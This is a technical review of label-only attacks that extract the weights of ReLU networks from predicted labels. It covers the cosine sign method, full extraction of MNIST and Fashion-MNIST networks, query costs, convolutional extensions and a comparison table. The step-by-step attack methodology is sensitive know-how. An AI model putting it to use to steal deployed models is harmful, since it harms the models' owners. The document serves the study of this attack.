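Ito and colleagues rightly object that this shortcut doesn't generalise, because dual points with all earlier neurons on are hard to find in networks with trained or ordinary random weights. The demonstration does show that an attacker can combine all the steps using only labels, even with ten outputs, but it avoids the difficulty that made the sign test so demanding in the photograph network.

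### Signs from the angle of the boundary

The main advance in Ito and colleagues' 2026 paper is the cosine method, which finds signs without new queries by using the two normals the attacker has already measured at each dual point. The normal on the target neuron's active side contains a multiple of that neuron's signature, while the normal on the inactive side contains only contributions from other neurons. The signature should therefore usually line up better with the active-side normal.

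The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how well they line up. Its square is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. The earlier example with three inputs and three classes has a neuron with signature (1, 1, 0), which bends the boundary of every class pair:

| Classes | Normal, inactive side | Normal, active side | Squared cosine, inactive | Squared cosine, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
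| 1 and 3 | (−1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 and 2 | (−1, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The pair 1–3 does not identify the correct side, but the other two pairs both do. The attacker averages the difference between the two squared cosines over all the neuron's dual points, which can come from any mix of class pairs. A pair whose classes have nearly equal factors for the neuron adds little to the average, because the two normals are almost the same.

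This simple comparison fails in deeper layers because the earlier layers stretch some directions much more than others, and because training makes many neurons in a layer point in similar directions. Ito and colleagues correct for the stretching by mapping the normals back to the target layer's input space. They then give less weight to directions shared by many of the layer's other signatures.

For a layer of width d, Ito and colleagues estimate that the squared cosine averages about 2/d on the inactive side and 6/d on the active side. The difference averages 4/d, with a standard deviation of about √80/d from one dual point to the next. The average over N dual points is then √N × 4/√80 standard errors above zero, so about 45 dual points are needed to reach three standard errors. This number doesn't depend on the layer's width, because d cancels out. The estimate treats the cosines as independent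 normal variables and assumes that about half the neurons are on.

The cosine method was tested on a 784-128⁽⁵⁾-10 network trained on MNIST, with 50 dual points per neuron. In hidden layers two to five, it recovered 506 of 510 signs correctly. The walking method got 337 right from the same dual points, and guessing would get about 255. All 456 decisions that the cosine method marked as highly confident were correct.

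A further check corrected all four. Once the attacker knows most signs in a layer, they can rule out many neurons as inactive at a given dual point. Suppose the signatures of the remaining neurons, other than the target, don't span every possible normal. The normal on the target's inactive side must still lie in their span, but the normal on its active side usually doesn't, so a single dual point can determine the sign. In the first layer of this network, the check works from the start, because the 127 other neurons can't span 784 dimensions.

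Fifty dual points per neuron are too few for the walking method, so the test shows only that the cosine method needs far fewer points than the walking method. Ito and colleagues gave both methods exact signatures, dual points and earlier layers, so this was not a label-only test.

### Full extraction of trained networks

Ito and colleagues trained four ten-class networks, two on MNIST and two on Fashion-MNIST, and extracted them using only the predicted labels. Each network has 784 inputs and four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons.

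Besides removing false signatures, Ito and colleagues have to find weights that stay hidden because an earlier neuron is off at all of the target neuron's known dual points. They start from one of these points and follow the dual space until the earlier neuron is about to switch on. They then step slightly further and look for a new dual point nearby. If this fails from up to 16 starting points, or if the target neuron has no dual point where the earlier neuron is on, they recover the missing weight from the next layer with cross-layer extraction.

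The attack assigns signs in order of confidence, using each new sign to improve the remaining decisions, and then checks the whole layer. Each measured normal should be a combination of the signatures of the neurons that are active on that side of the dual point. The attack counts the normals that break this rule, makes the sign flip that removes the most violations, and repeats until no single flip reduces the count.

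The attacks produced these results:

| Network | Dual points | Queries | Hidden neurons recovered | Time for signatures | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four hidden layers | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 64 of 64 | 25 seconds | 98.477% |
| MNIST, six hidden layers | 400,000 | 106 billion | 93 of 96 | 66 minutes | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST, four hidden layers | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 64 of 64 | 3 minutes | 100.000% |
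| Fashion-MNIST, six hidden layers | 400,000 | 106 billion | 95 of 96 | 47 minutes | 99.744% |

The four missing neurons were active for at most 1% of Gaussian inputs. None of the networks had an always-active neuron, so the experiment didn't test the original use of cross-layer extraction. Each recovered neuron's signature differed from the true one by at most 9.34 × 10⁻⁶ after both were scaled to length one.

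Almost all of the 2^32.3 and 2^36.6 queries went to collecting dual points, which took about 265,000 queries each. The deeper networks took 20 times as many queries because Ito and colleagues collected 20 times as many dual points for them. They don't report the minimum number of dual points needed. At 1,000 queries per second, the smaller attacks would take about two months and the larger ones more than three years. If the number of queries per dual point grows in proportion to the number of inputs, collecting a million dual points for the photograph network would take about a trillion queries.

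The copy of the four-layer MNIST network had the lowest agreement with its original, giving a different label for 1,523 of 100,000 inputs. This is hard to explain. Ito and colleagues name numerical errors and unrecovered neurons as possible causes of disagreement, but they recovered every hidden neuron in this network. The reported error in the signatures looks too small to cause that many disagreements, though it doesn't cover the biases or the output layer, where the error could be larger.

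Ito and colleagues list all ten output units as recovered with no additional queries, but they don't explain how, and the paper doesn't link to any code. An output layer of this size needs 152 independent boundary equations. The dual points they already had could have supplied these, since even the smallest attack collected 20,000 such points, but whether the points cover enough class pairs depends on the network.

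### What Gaussian inputs leave untested

Ito and colleagues measured all four agreement figures on Gaussian noise. A handwritten digit is mostly blank, with a few connected strokes, while Gaussian noise has an unrelated value at every pixel, about half of them negative. The two kinds of input probably fall in different ReLU cells, so a copy could be nearly perfect on noise and still make mistakes on digits. Ito and colleagues do not report agreement on the MNIST or Fashion-MNIST test images, although it would be easy to measure.

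A neuron that is almost always off on noise might respond strongly to a particular stroke in a real digit. If any of the four missing neurons is like this, the copy lacks a neuron that the original uses to recognise real digits, and a test on noise would hardly show the loss.

High agreement also means less if the original network gives most noise inputs the same label. If 95% of them had the label 8, a copy that always returned 8 would score 95%. The paper doesn't give the distribution of labels, so it is unclear how often the test reached the rarer classes. A separate agreement figure for each of the ten classes would show whether the copy has learned them all. The very small signature errors don't depend on the test inputs, so they are stronger evidence than the agreement figures that the hidden layers were extracted correctly.

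### Larger networks and other designs

Chen and colleagues made the attack faster in their 2026 paper by changing how it groups dual points. At any dual point, the neuron's signature lies in the plane spanned by the two normals. If two dual points share a neuron, their planes share that direction, so the four normals span at most three dimensions, whereas they usually span four if the neurons differ. This test uses four vectors, while the original uses about twice as many vectors as the layer has inputs, and it works whichever classes meet at the two points. Their other test compares approximate signatures and is faster still. It grouped 2,000 dual points from the photograph network in about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the original method.

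They used only labels to attack a 64-64⁽⁴⁾-10 network trained on MNIST:

| Hidden layer | Signatures recovered | Time | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 of 64 | 3 minutes | 21 million |
| 2 | 64 of 64 | 4.2 hours | 1.8 billion |
| 3 | 26 of 64 | 6.6 hours | 4.9 billion |

With 256 hidden neurons, this network is larger than those that Ito and colleagues extracted in full, but the experiment covers only signatures and stops partway through the third layer. The second layer took about 6,000 queries per dual point, close to the number needed to measure two normals with 64 inputs. Ito and colleagues' attacks took 265,000 queries per dual point, but on networks with about 12 times as many inputs.

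Chen and colleagues used white-box access to find the dual points of the 832-neuron photograph network, then did the remaining steps from those points. They recovered all 256 signatures in the first layer and 238 of 256 in the second, in a total of 10.5 hours. They estimate that the original grouping method would need about 826,000 hours, or 94 years, for the first layer alone, assuming each comparison takes more than two seconds, as it did in a small trial. But a machine that does ten trillion operations per second would need about six weeks, going by the method's theoretical operation count.

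The attack also extends to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image, so dual points from different neurons can help recover the same weights. Many of these networks use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. The decision boundary can then bend where two values in a window tie, and this bend reveals the difference between two neurons' weights.

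Using only labels, Chen and colleagues recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a digit-recognition network that normally has ten outputs. The two layers have about 2,600 weights and biases, and recovering them took 12.7 hours and 2.1 billion queries. The experiment left out the fully connected layers that follow. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier label-only attack by Sun and colleagues, which took 191 hours to recover the second convolutional layer of a version of LeNet-5 that uses average pooling.

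Two other works address parts of the attack on fully connected networks. According to Chen and colleagues, Canales-Martínez and Santos recovered the output layer and adapted an earlier method that finds signs by solving a system of equations. Canales-Martínez and Santos used test networks trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and, as their title indicates, extract only some of the layers. Biswas and colleagues' statistical fit works for any number of classes, but it allows errors in the hidden layers, so good label agreement would not show that an attacker had recovered the original weights.

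### The experiments compared

Ten outputs are standard in these experiments because MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 all have ten classes. The one exception among the multi-class tests is in Ito and colleagues' 2025 paper, where a small check of an assumption about the rank of a matrix used a 4-10-3 network trained on Iris, a dataset of three kinds of flower.

None of the experiments in the table below varies only the number of classes. They show that an attack can handle ten classes, but not whether it would need more or fewer queries with three or a hundred. A simple test would be to train networks with identical hidden layers on two, five and ten of the MNIST digits and count the queries needed to extract each. Comparing the published single-output and ten-output attacks can't isolate the effect of the number of classes, because the attacks also differ in method and the networks in depth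 and width.

The table lists the main tests on fully connected networks. "Supplied data" means the researchers gave the attack exact dual points or weights, which a real attacker would have to measure.

| Study | Network | Outputs | Hidden neurons | Trained | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (2024) | 784-2-1 and 3072-2-1 | 1 | 2 | yes | labels only | full extraction |
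| Carlini and colleagues (2025) | 3072-256⁽³⁾-64-10 | 10 | 832 | yes | white-box | all hidden layers, each with the earlier layers known |
| Carlini and colleagues (later update) | 32-32⁽³⁾-10 | 10 | 96 | no | labels only | full extraction |
| Ito and colleagues (2025) | MNIST networks of three widths | 10 | 64, 128 or 256 per layer | yes | supplied data | always-active neurons in one layer |
| Ito and colleagues (2026) | 784-128⁽⁵⁾-10 | 10 | 640 | yes | supplied data | 506 of 510 signs |
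| Ito and colleagues (2026) | 784-16⁽⁴⁾-10 | 10 | 64 | yes | labels only | full extraction |
| Ito and colleagues (2026) | 784-16⁽⁶⁾-10 | 10 | 96 | yes | labels only | all but one to three hidden neurons |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | 64-64⁽⁴⁾-10 | 10 | 256 | yes | labels only | 154 signatures |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | 3072-256⁽³⁾-64-10 | 10 | 832 | yes | white-box search for dual points | 494 signatures |
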